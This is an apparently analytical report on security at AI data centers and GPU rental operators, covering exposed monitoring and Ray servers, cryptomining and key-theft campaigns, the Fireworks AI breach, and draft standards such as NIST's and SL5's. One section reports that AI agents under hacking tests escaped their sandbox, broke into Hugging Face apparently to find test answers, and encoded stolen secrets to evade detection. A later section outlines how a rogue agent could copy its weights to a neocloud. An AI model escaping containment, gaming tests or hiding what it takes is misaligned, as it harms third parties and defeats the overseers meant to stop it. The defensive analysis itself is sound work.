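This was the customers' mistake under the usual division of responsibility, because a tenant with administrator rights decides what to install. Any of these customers could have prevented the exposure by configuring the tool to accept connections only on a private network address.

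The operator still controls the network that connects the page to the internet, so it could block incoming connections to well-known monitoring ports and let customers open the ones they need. It could also scan its own addresses regularly, as Lava did, and warn customers about what it finds. Neither measure requires access to the customer's server. Nvidia could have shipped the tool with safer settings, and eventually did for the diagnostic pages.

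Three parties could each have closed the gap, and each could assume that another would. Yakir Kadkoda, Lava's chief technology officer, told Cybernews (*Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*) that providers are expanding faster than they can secure their systems, while customers often don't know what they are exposing. Lava sells security, so it benefits from this message, but the Voltage Park case fits it well.

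A standard that covered only the software operators install themselves would have missed all 71 of Voltage Park's exposed DCGM servers. Voltage Park had the largest group of these servers but less than 4% of the total, so securing them alone would have barely reduced the exposure. A rule that every operator blocks these ports by default would have prevented most of it.

### From a few thousand Ray servers to 230,000

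Two reports on the same attack campaign give counts of exposed Ray servers that differ by a factor of about 46. *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) cites the security company Oligo's figure of more than 230,000 in November 2025, up from a few thousand when Oligo discovered the first attacks on Ray in early 2024. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* gives a figure of just over 5,000.

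Neither account explains the scanning method. Growth in Ray's popularity might explain part of the rise since 2024, but it can't explain two such different figures for the same campaign. Differences in method easily could:

- **The unit.** Ray normally runs its dashboard on one main server per cluster. A cluster of 500 servers could count as one if the scanner looks for dashboards, or as 500 if it counts every machine with an open Ray connection.
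- **The period.** Rented machines often change addresses. If 5,000 Ray servers were online at any moment and each got a new address every day, a database that kept its results for 46 days would list 230,000 addresses.
- **The test.** A scanner may count every machine whose reply looks like Ray's, including decoys and unrelated programs. A stricter one counts only machines whose job interface responds without a login. The surest test would be to submit a job, but that means running code on a stranger's computer.

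The low figure of 5,000 machines also has problems. Daily Security Review calls them "infected" in its summary but only publicly accessible in its main text. It also names a version of Ray that supposedly fixed the flaw, but the flaw was a missing login, which had no official fix for a long time.

Thousands of Ray servers were probably exposed, but the figure of 230,000 is too uncertain to use as a count of clusters that attackers could take over, let alone clusters they had already taken over. A scan can show that a server is exposed, but investigators need other evidence, such as unknown programs running on it, to establish that someone broke in.

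### How much of this applies to frontier developers

ClusterMAX rates managed clusters, in which the provider sets up Slurm or Kubernetes for the customer. *ClusterMAX 3.0* jokingly describes its ideal reader as a startup founder with millions of dollars to spend on computing and no experience running a large fleet. Frontier developers mostly rent bare metal, install their own software and restrict the operator's access, so many of the faults affect them less.

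| Fault | Risk to a developer that runs its own software on bare metal |
|---|---|
| Monitoring key for all tenants | Reveals activity if the operator still collects measurements |
| Default InfiniBand partition left active | Serious if other tenants use the same fabric |
| DPU reachable from the server | Serious, because an earlier tenant may have altered it |
| Operator's login key for every server | None if the developer has removed the operator's access |
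| Kubernetes control plane with several tenants | None if the developer runs its own |
| Outdated container software | Depends on the developer's own updates |
| Public monitoring pages | Depends on the developer's settings and the operator's firewall |

The network faults matter more on bare metal, because the operator has to enforce isolation in the fabric and on the DPU. Oracle, which rents bare-metal clusters to several tenants on one InfiniBand fabric, warns that mistakes there can make the boundaries between tenants "porous". To isolate tenants who have full administrator rights, it had to add controls that InfiniBand doesn't provide by default. Operators with fewer engineers may not be able to add such controls.

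A developer that leases a whole site, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, doesn't share the network fabric with other tenants. It still depends on the operator's management network and on how well the operator cleaned the machines beforehand. SemiAnalysis tested clusters that providers had prepared for it, so its results don't show how often frontier developers catch these problems themselves.

Some operators are trying to reduce how much their customers have to trust them. In October 2026, CoreWeave announced that customers could keep their own encryption keys, approve each visit by CoreWeave's support staff, and require attestation from a server before releasing any secrets to it. It still only planned to protect data in use, starting with selected bare-metal systems. If these controls work, a fault at the operator becomes less dangerous, and the case for common practice is weaker for developers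 that use them. But CoreWeave was describing its own product, and it already had the highest rating. Customers of weaker providers, who need such controls more, are probably less likely to get them.

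## Incidents that spread from one operator to another

A weak setting at one operator endangers the others only if an attacker can get from one organization to the next. Attackers have done this several times since 2020, sometimes with stolen logins and sometimes through software that many organizations run. Some victims have published timelines detailed enough to work out how long each waited for a warning.

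### Supercomputers in Germany and Britain, 2020

In May 2020, intruders used researchers' login credentials to move between university and national supercomputers. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) gives an hour-by-hour account of the response he led at the University of Bath.

Bath's machine, Balena, had 3,000 processor cores and 400 users. British researchers usually start on a university machine and get accounts on regional and national machines as their work grows. They log in with SSH, a standard program for controlling a remote computer, and many replace the password with an SSH key, a file stored on the machine they log in from. Users can protect this file with a passphrase, but may leave it blank. SSH also keeps a list of the computers each user has connected to. An intruder in one account could therefore find a working key and a list of places to try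 it.

The center at the other end can't easily prevent this. Its administrators see only the public half of each key, so they don't know whether the user has protected the private half, or even which machine it is on. Even if each of 400 users had only an independent 1% chance of keeping an unprotected key to another center, the chance of at least one such key would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%.

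Bath later dated the start of the attack on Balena to May 3. The first warning arrived on May 11 at 11:23 p.m., when Balena's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email about problems at ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. He was on the mailing list for that email only because of his connection with a regional center. The German center in Jülich had warned ARCHER through the manufacturer Cray, whose German office told its British office.

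The next afternoon, Bath found an account through which the intruders could reach Balena. It notified the incident response team for British universities, and that evening it blocked outgoing connections from the machine. An email reporting the break-in to the team then did not arrive because the mail system had classified the incident messages as spam. Bath took Balena offline at 3:27 p.m. on May 13, 40 hours after the first warning.

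Just before midnight, a regional center sent the names and checksums of two files the intruders had left behind. Such traces are called indicators of compromise, and they help other sites recognize the same intruder. A checksum matches only files with identical contents, so the checksums were of little use if the intruders had built the files afresh on each machine, as some people suspected. The names were more helpful. Davenport remarked that nobody could have a legitimate reason to keep a file with one of those names and those special privileges.

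An administrator can search for a file name in minutes, so earlier indicators might have exposed the intruders days sooner. But the indicators would not have fixed the flaw that gave the intruders administrator rights. Bath didn't know what that flaw was when it put Balena back into service on May 22, and Davenport says the university community still didn't know six years later.

Davenport criticizes both international and national communication. The regional centers kept information to themselves, and universities with no link to one of these centers were much worse off than Bath. Bath could also have required a second login factor, which would have stopped most uses of a stolen key whatever the other centers did.

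### The campaigns against Ray

The attackers who took over Ray clusters didn't need stolen credentials, because Ray accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it. The Hacker News (2025) places the first wave of attacks between September 2023 and March 2024, when Oligo disclosed it under the name ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the clusters and stole secrets and data from them.

In a later campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, infected clusters helped find and infect others. The attackers used Ray's own job placement to run their program on every server in a cluster. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the program then spread by itself to other exposed clusters around the world. The victims did no business with each other and shared no users.

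Oligo came across the campaign in early November 2025, after noticing that some of its customers ran Ray. The evidence suggested that the attackers might have been active since September 2024. They had limited their processor use to about 60% and named their programs after ordinary system services.

The attackers also kept their GPU use out of Ray's monitoring. On one cluster, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU activity. The mining program ran as a separate process, and the dashboard apparently did not detect its GPU use.

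An operator can guard against false readings by measuring power outside the server's operating system, for example through the baseboard management controller (BMC) or a meter in the rack. Mining draws power, so high consumption on a supposedly idle machine is a good reason to investigate. The check is less useful on a cluster training at full load, where power consumption is already high and mining would be more likely to show up as a slower training job.

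Oligo's attempts to disrupt the campaign had limited success. The attackers distributed their program through GitLab, a site for hosting code, and infected machines checked there for updates every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on November 5. By November 10 the attackers were using GitHub instead, and when their files there disappeared on November 17, they replaced them the same day. Removing the files interrupted updates but did not close the job interface on any cluster. Only the clusters' owners could do that, and Oligo had no easy way to reach them.

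A fix doesn't solve the problem if operators fail to install it. In 2026, another mining campaign infected more than 3,400 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. Most of them appeared to run outdated AI software such as LiteLLM, which passes requests to AI models from many companies. A LiteLLM fix that probably closed the attackers' route came out in April, before widespread scanning for victims began in May. The network company Lumen, which was tracking the campaign, blocked traffic to and from the attackers' control servers. This gave some protection even to operators that had done nothing, but the attackers were still infecting new machines when Lumen published its findings.

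An operator that closed Ray's job interface or updated LiteLLM promptly was reasonably safe from these attacks, even if the attackers controlled many other clusters. The campaigns therefore give good reason to make default settings safer, since those protect careless operators. They are only weak evidence that compromises at other operators put a careful operator at risk.

### Keys stolen from AI platforms in October 2026

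At least 14 platforms for building and running AI applications reported security incidents in October and early November 2026, according to a count by Wiz cited in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The attackers mostly sought environment variables, the settings from which a customer's program reads its passwords and access keys. Wiz describes the attacks as agentic, meaning that AI agents carried out at least part of them. It found no flaw common to all the platforms and not enough evidence to attribute the attacks to one group.

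A stolen key to an AI service lets a thief run models at someone else's expense or sell that access. Security companies call this LLMjacking. Wiz followed two companies whose keys had leaked through one of the platforms. In both cases, someone tested the key with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft.

Heavy use came much later. One company's key was used for 14 to 120 requests a day until the fourth day, when a 30-hour run of about 800,000 requests began. The other company's key appeared after a week in what looked like a pool of keys for resale, and one address used it to send about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. At list prices, the two companies' combined bills would have exceeded $100,000.

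A warning within half an hour is hardly realistic, but one within three days could have prevented most of this cost. An access key that expired after a day would have prevented it without any warning. Spending limits would also have helped. Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, recommends them in Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). During their heaviest use, the two keys ran up charges at an average of at least $2,300 an hour, so a limit of $1,000 a day would have cut off a typical key in less than half an hour.

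Some platforms warned people quickly. OpenCode, whose service stores users' keys for several AI companies, was breached on October 16. The next day, it told affected users to replace their keys. It also contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It called the incident a large-scale distillation attack, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model on them. If that is right, the thieves wanted to copy some of the models' abilities as well as get free computing, and they could copy those abilities without access to the weights.

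Northflank learned of its problem on October 30, when Wiz alerted it. Northflank told its customers to assume that every environment variable had leaked and to replace all their credentials. Some customers then reported unauthorized use of their AI keys.

Unauthorized activity on Brev, Nvidia's cloud platform for developers, ran from October 4 to October 20, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. The intruders may have obtained SSH keys that Brev had set up for access to customers' virtual machines. Nvidia replaced the keys on the customers' machines and said it had found no evidence of misuse, but it did not explain how the intruders got in.

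Brev's keys were the same kind that the intruders used to move between supercomputers in 2020. Bath's administrators couldn't see where their users kept private keys, let alone replace them. Brev held its customers' keys in one place, so one break-in could expose many of them, but Nvidia could also replace them without waiting for each customer to act. Storing keys centrally is reasonable if the platform notices a theft quickly, but this one took 16 days to notice.

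### From a hosting company to Fireworks AI's customers

The breach at Fireworks AI, which runs open AI models for other companies, most resembles the danger facing a developer that rents from many operators. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that a cloud provider hosting Fireworks's research and development machines had a security incident on October 23, 2026, and that the attackers used it to enter Fireworks's development systems on October 24 and reach customers' data from there. It says Fireworks noticed suspicious activity the same day.

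The breach also affected Fireworks's customers. Uber had to notify almost 150,000 drivers that someone had stolen their personal data. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, said that the breach affected less than 1% of its workspaces. The attackers also obtained an access key that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, had given to Fireworks. The key exposed data containing more credentials, which the attackers used to publish a malicious extension. Cursor notified its customers on October 30 and blocked the last activity it detected on November 1.

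In about a week, the attack had spread from a hosting company to its tenant, then to the tenant's customer and possibly to that customer's users. Cursor could have had excellent security on its own servers and still lost the key it had given to Fireworks. It could have limited the damage by giving the key fewer permissions and keeping other credentials out of the data the key could access. Fireworks might have stopped the attack earlier by preventing its development machines from accessing customer data.

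Fireworks said model weights were among the exposed data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. Accounts differ on when the weights were exposed. Инк lists them with the data exposed in the attack of October 24. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relies on Bloomberg, connects partly finished models with a separate breach that Fireworks had reported at the start of October. In its bulletin about that earlier breach, quoted by Infobae, Fireworks said there was no evidence that anyone had accessed models.

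Fireworks mainly runs models that anyone can download, so the sensitive weights were probably versions that customers had trained further on their own data. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a frontier developer's weights were involved. But the attackers moved from a host to its tenant, and a thief of frontier weights might take the same route.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

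People had left the first credentials used in the Hugging Face intrusion in public. OpenAI's technical report describes 14 Hugging Face user credentials that an agent found in a public dataset on July 10. These gave access to ordinary user accounts, but not to the company's internal systems. From July 11, flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing exposed credentials for its own servers. One of these gave access to several internal clusters because a setup error had given a shared account full administrator rights, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

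The attack also involved customers of other companies. One customer of the cloud company Modal had published an application that let anyone on the internet run code, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this to Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). Modal's own platform was not breached. The agents stored stolen material in another account, at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

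Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. According to noze, several of its security systems raised alerts, but nobody connected them or gave them enough priority while the attack was under way. The company cut off the agents' access on July 13, two days after they first reached its servers, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. By then, it had replaced the affected credentials and told the police. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not who was running them.

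Hugging Face had difficulty working out which credentials to replace because the agents had encoded much of what they took. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked requests containing attack code, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. An operator that expects to rely on AI in an emergency would do well to test beforehand whether its chosen model will accept such requests.

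OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. In early July, responders repaired the package proxy that the agents had taken over, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of that response did not know about the earlier observations or did not understand their importance. Teams within OpenAI had failed to share information, much as supercomputing centers had in 2020.

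The day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's systems led to a new investigation, and the next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as when OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package proxy and the same Organization 1 account in its own evidence.

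Identifying the source took nine days from the first access to Hugging Face's servers. If the companies had compared evidence when they spoke on July 17, they might have found the match three days sooner, assuming Hugging Face had already come across the proxy's name. That could have mattered a good deal to OpenAI, because the agents gained administrator access to one of its own clusters on July 19.

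OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident on July 21 and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the July 19 alert, but it gives OpenAI slightly too much credit, because Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion into its own systems six days earlier.

The only customer content lost was five datasets related to the hacking tests, according to Hugging Face's timeline as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

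### Rogue agents and neoclouds

Sutskever's warning that rogue agents might take over a neocloud goes well beyond what happened in July. The agents took credentials, data and source code, but neither company has reported that they copied a model's weights. They ran on OpenAI's accelerators throughout, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down their workloads. It had done so by July 23, and it later locked the weights away.

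An agent that had copied its weights to a neocloud would be harder to stop, because its developer would no longer control the machines. To do this, it would need access to the weights, a way to move perhaps terabytes of data, and enough accelerators at the other end. In the Ray campaigns, criminals hijacked accelerators on many clusters and went unnoticed for months. In the July incident, agents gained administrator rights at two companies. Nobody has shown an agent doing all of this together outside a test, so the warning is still a forecast, but each ability it depends on now looks plausible.

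Operators could prepare for such incidents by agreeing on whom to call. If OpenAI's agents had established themselves on a neocloud's machines, the neocloud would have seen an unknown program using its GPUs, and OpenAI would have seen an odd alert. Each might have investigated alone, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

### Which measures would have shortened the incidents

| Incident | How it crossed between organizations | Time lost | What might have shortened it |
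|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, 2020 | Users' SSH keys | 8 days before Bath heard of it | Direct warnings between centers, a second login factor |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | The same open interface in Ray | Up to 14 months before Oligo found it | A login required by default |
| Brev | Possibly SSH keys held by the platform | 16 days of unauthorized activity | Keys that expire quickly |
| Fireworks AI | A shared host, then access keys | 6 days before Cursor told its customers | Narrow keys, separate development systems |
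| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Exposed user credentials | 9 days to identify the source | Comparing evidence at first contact |

Every case except the spread of ShadowRay 2.0 involved credentials. Where a stolen credential worked often depended on which operators shared customers or users. A researcher with accounts at three centers connected all three, even if the centers had no other dealings.

The cases differ in how well an organization could protect itself. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, this depends on *q*, the chance that a break-in at an unprotected partner spreads to an operator that has paid for protection. In the Ray attacks, *q* was close to zero because a closed interface kept the attackers out. It was higher at Bath, because an intruder with a valid key looked like the researcher who owned it. For a company like Cursor that must give a supplier a key, *q* can be higher still.

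Even so, each organization could have reduced *q* without anyone else's help. Bath could have required a second login factor, Cursor could have restricted its key, and Hugging Face could have searched its public datasets for exposed credentials and canceled them. Hardening one's own site can therefore still help, but it has to cover every key the organization gives out as well as the machines it owns.

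The case for common practice is strong for warnings, because an organization can't warn itself about something it hasn't seen. Bath needed information that people in Jülich and Edinburgh already had, and Oligo knew about infected clusters whose owners didn't know they were infected. Sending a file name or account name takes very little work compared with rebuilding a cluster.

Warnings are less effective as attacks get faster. The agents went from controlling one program at Hugging Face to administering several clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison. A warning that passes through four offices, as the one from Jülich did, would arrive far too late, and even a same-day email might. Operators would also need credentials that expire or shut off automatically, and warnings that other operators' systems can act on without waiting for someone to read them.

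### Thefts that nobody reports

Most of the known incidents involve mining or stolen credentials, partly because victims are more likely to notice those crimes. Mining uses processors and power, and charges from a stolen AI key appear on the victim's bill. A copied checkpoint is harder to notice because the developer still has the original and the training run continues.

Several of these intrusions lasted long enough for a much larger theft. The 16 days of unauthorized activity at Brev would have been enough time to copy a two-terabyte model more than 80 times over a one-gigabit connection. There is no sign that anyone did this, or that such a model was within reach, but the calculation illustrates how much a frontier developer could lose by responding slowly.

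Victims may also be unable to tell what they have lost. During the investigation, Davenport told the university's leadership that there was no evidence either way about whether the intruders had taken anything. The press had attributed the attacks to cryptocurrency mining, but he suspected that the mining might have been meant to hide a theft.

Companies that discover a theft may keep it quiet to protect their reputation, unless a law or contract requires them to report it. Wiz's count depends largely on what the platforms chose to publish, and in November Wiz still listed a possible attack on the GPU rental company RunPod as unconfirmed. Public records therefore show that attackers move between organizations, and roughly how, but not how often. None of these cases involved an intruder moving between two operators that held the same frontier model, which would matter most to a developer like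 Anthropic.

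## Standards for AI data centers and what they leave out

Several organizations have started writing security rules for AI data centers. Their documents are good evidence of what experts think operators should do, but weak evidence of what operators do or whether the rules work, especially since the new ones are all voluntary for private companies.

### Why general standards fit training clusters badly

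Data centers already have plenty of security standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 report from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, looks at several of the most widely used. They include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its AI Risk Management Framework, and its large catalog of security controls, SP 800-53. They also include the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 scheme for auditing service companies, and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

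The foundation found these standards effective for the data centers they were written for, and many of their controls also apply to AI. But the standards were not designed for training clusters, where some of their assumptions do not hold.

General standards focus on traffic that enters or leaves a data center. They also call for dividing the internal network into segments and inspecting traffic between them. In a training cluster, most traffic stays inside the network fabric, which has no inspection points and runs too fast for most monitoring tools.

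General standards also fit checkpoints poorly. An operator following one might reasonably treat checkpoints as backups and keep several copies in case a disk fails. But each copy contains the whole model, so every extra copy is another place a thief could steal it from.

Operators usually respond to a suspected intrusion by disconnecting the affected machines, which is expensive during training. If 10,000 accelerators rent for an assumed $3 an hour each, leaving them idle for a day costs $720,000. An engineer with one ambiguous alert has a strong reason to wait before disconnecting them. The industry also has no common names for events such as checkpoint tampering, which makes it harder for operators to report and compare incidents.

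The foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and the management plane as the most sensitive network on the site. It also recommends response plans specifically for stolen weights and sabotaged training. BMC research and the incidents of 2026 support this advice.

However, the report covers only data centers with a single owner and a single tenant. The foundation warns that other ownership arrangements make the problem much more complicated, and a developer that rents from seven operators has several such arrangements at once.

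In the longer term, the foundation favors overlays, which adapt an existing standard to a particular kind of system. SP 800-53 has many blanks for each organization to fill in. For example, one control calls for a diverse set of technologies in whichever components the organization chooses, so an operator could comply by choosing unimportant ones. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, an overlay, fills in this blank with the encryption devices on links between sites and requires at least two from different suppliers. Once an overlay fills in the blanks, customers can compare operators more easily.

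### NIST's route from supercomputers to AI

NIST first addressed the security of supercomputers. SP 800-223, published in 2024, introduced the four-zone model and analyzed the threats to each zone. SP 800-234 then added a security overlay, which NIST developed with other agencies, national laboratories, industry and universities. SP 800-239, a July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, examines how AI data centers differ from supercomputers. It responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

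Guo and Tomlinson describe 14 threats and challenges. Several closely match the experiments and audits, including malicious firmware, leaks between tenants, silent data corruption and attacks on the links between sites. Others arise because many AI data centers also serve the public. Outsiders can slow the service down by sending queries that take a lot of computation to answer, or collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. Like Thiergart and colleagues, Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as potential insiders.

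Their recommendations fall into six groups:

- stronger protection for the access zone, including records of queries and answers
- extensive monitoring and logging, with evidence ready for auditors
- "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network, combined with hardware roots of trust and confidential computing
- human approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service
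- training software that can continue after a failure
- security and testing from the first stages of design

The recommendation about failures could also help with security. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique in which the remaining servers recompute only the work that a failed server lost, without returning to the last checkpoint. If removing a suspicious server sets training back by minutes instead of hours, operators can remove one on weaker evidence. Zero trust is harder to apply in the fabric because RDMA requests bypass the receiving server's processor.

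The recommendations' main weakness is that they are too general to check. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a bare-metal customer could plant malicious firmware, but they don't tell operators to rewrite the firmware between customers. They also don't mention closing the internal channel to the BMC or removing tenants from the default InfiniBand partition. An operator could adopt all six groups of recommendations and still have the faults that Nanos and colleagues found.

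The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, its power and cooling controls, the staff and the supply chain to a separate effort, although it discusses insiders and suppliers as threats. Yet confidential computing, one of the draft's main solutions, depends partly on the locks and staff vetting that the draft excludes. TEE.fail showed that anyone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat this protection.

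Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026. Guo and Tomlinson intend it as groundwork for later guidelines, so even a final version would not be a complete standard. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley notes that it could still become a requirement for federal contractors, as earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, did. Wiley also observes that the draft calls security a shared responsibility of operators, users and model owners but focuses mostly on operators.

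### A standard for resisting the most capable states

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, has a much narrower purpose. It wants frontier developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. Its technical group has about 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data center companies.

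The first version, from March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip features and staff vetting. It leaves most ordinary controls to existing standards and later versions, so a site could meet every requirement in this version while running an outdated scheduler.

Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own research. They expect the most capable models to be worth more to such a company for doing research than as products, so it could cut them off from the internet. The draft is therefore much less useful for models that the public uses, because those have to run at sites with outside connections.

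#### Controls for accelerators

The draft requires an accelerator to protect the weights even from its own server. Data arrives encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data and doing the calculation. It encrypts the results before restoring the server's access to that memory. An intruder with full administrator rights on the server can't override these steps.

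The accelerator must also refuse to run any code without a valid signature, down to the individual operations that make up a calculation. An attacker might still combine approved operations in a harmful way. For example, one approved operation might copy weights into a buffer, and another might send the contents of a buffer to the server. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no defense against it.

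They suggest two possible defenses. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, programmers could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these don't leak data, alone or in combination. It is not yet known whether either approach is practical for training.

Chipmakers have to build these features in before they finalize a design, so developers need to request them years ahead. A small neocloud has little influence over Nvidia's plans, and no operator can add a missing chip feature by hardening a single site. This is therefore one of the better cases for customers to agree on what they want.

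#### Controls for networks and buildings

Each weight enclave has a hardware limit on outgoing data, and the draft leaves the exact rate open. The limit works only if the useful output is much smaller than the model. At a limit of 500 kilobits per second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about a year. An AI agent that writes 100 tokens a second, at four bytes each, produces 3.2 kilobits per second, so about 156 agents would reach the limit. A company automating its research might want thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the models' reasoning before the output leaves the enclave. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, the same limit would support about 1,560 agents.

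The buildings would resemble those that intelligence agencies use for secret material. They would normally have no windows, and wireless devices would be banned. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. Racks holding the most sensitive models would need shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because a spy might otherwise learn something from those emissions.

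Some requirements depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. The draft requires screening all outside data for hidden attacks on AI models, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods can't stop a sophisticated attacker. They require developers to keep the data separate until it passes screening and to invest in better detection. These are sensible precautions, but an operator could comply fully and still train on poisoned data.

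The task force is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers, according to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training program. These prototypes should show which controls are practical.

#### Where companies may need governments

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their own staff well enough. Their draft includes a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, interviews with references, and repeat checks every 13 months for people in the most sensitive roles. But a company can use only sources it can legally access, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor employees. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from governments, or new laws.

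Governments also restrict who can use some of the equipment. The US National Security Agency certifies a class of network encryption devices that only the government and its contractors can use. The Defense Department's Trusted Foundry program for chips has a similar restriction. These devices and chips might be better than what private companies can buy.

Inspection may be the most important role for governments. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that a facility meets the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. If a developer owns the building, the company certifying it is at least the one that would suffer the loss. A developer that rents would rely on certification by an operator that might bear only a small part of that loss.

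In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach this level. Nevo helped write the RAND report that defined the five levels. A government could plausibly vet staff and inspect buildings at a handful of sites, but it probably couldn't do so for all 323 rental companies that SemiAnalysis tracks.

The draft's contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Fluidstack. This suggests that these companies take the problem seriously, but the draft notes that contributing doesn't imply endorsement, and none of the companies has to implement the draft.

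### A European specification and two lists of risks

The European standards body ETSI addresses a broader market in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), a specification for designers of the hardware and software on which AI runs, in data centers or at smaller sites near users. The specification uses "shall" for mandatory requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters for tenant isolation.

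| Subject | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' data | No tenant can access another's content | Each tenant manages its own encryption keys |
| Other tenants' presence | | Tenants have difficulty finding out that others exist |
| Accelerators | Each tenant's share is for that tenant alone | Hardware enforces the separation |
| Startup and models | The platform checks its own software as it starts | The platform checks a model before using it |
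| Logs | Only authorized people can read them | Nobody can change them afterwards |

These rules would have covered some of the faults that auditors found. The monitoring key that could read every tenant's records would probably break the first mandatory rule. But the provider whose InfiniBand fabric listed 532 machines, including some that belonged to other customers, might only have gone against a recommendation.

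The specification fits bare-metal rental less well. It prohibits remote access to accounts with full administrator rights, but bare-metal customers pay for that access. ETSI may have meant only the platform's own accounts, but the text does not limit the rule to those. The specification's rules for isolating accelerators also focus mostly on tenants who share one chip, whereas frontier developers generally rent whole servers.

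Lists of common risks are less formal than standards and easier for a small company to use. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, has one called *Top 10 Neocloud & AI Data Center Security Risks*. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* describes another list of ten, written by Lava Labs. The Lava Labs list starts with compromised firmware and hardware, followed by weak networks, poor tenant isolation, exposed management systems and compromised suppliers. Lower entries include insecure building systems, careless handling of data, and gaps in certification.

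Lava Labs ranks the risks mainly by severity and puts slow patching last, because it is the easiest to detect and fix and the least likely to cause a catastrophe. But the attackers in the Ray campaigns used an open job interface, and many of the servers infected by another mining campaign in 2026 ran outdated software. A neocloud with few engineers should therefore probably start with updates and exposed interfaces, which take little work to fix, and then work on firmware.

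### Comparing the documents

| | NIST draft | SL5 draft | ETSI specification | Lava Labs list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended attacker | Anyone from criminals to states | The most capable states, and misaligned AI models | Hostile tenants and network intruders, with no levels | Not graded, with a focus on unrelated tenants |
| Layers covered | Computing, storage, access and management | Buildings, staff, suppliers, networks and accelerators | Hardware, operating software and AI software | Firmware, networks, management, suppliers and buildings |
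| Who is responsible | Shared, but mostly the operator | Mainly the AI developer, with demands on chipmakers | Platform designers | Builders and operators |
| Is compliance checked? | No | The company certifies its own facilities | The specification sets out no procedure | No |
| Legal force | None for private companies, though contracts may adopt it | None | None by itself | None |

The first three documents all call for hardware that checks the software starting on a machine, and for strong isolation of models while they are in use. Their agreement lends these measures some support, but the documents are not completely independent, because the SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST's catalog and the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the same catalog.

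The standards omit much of what would have helped in the known incidents. Neither American draft sets a deadline for installing updates or a procedure for operators to warn each other about intrusions, even though slow warnings prolonged several of those incidents. The SL5 draft does require contractors to pass security requirements on to their subcontractors, which could be a useful model for operators that depend on landlords and resellers.

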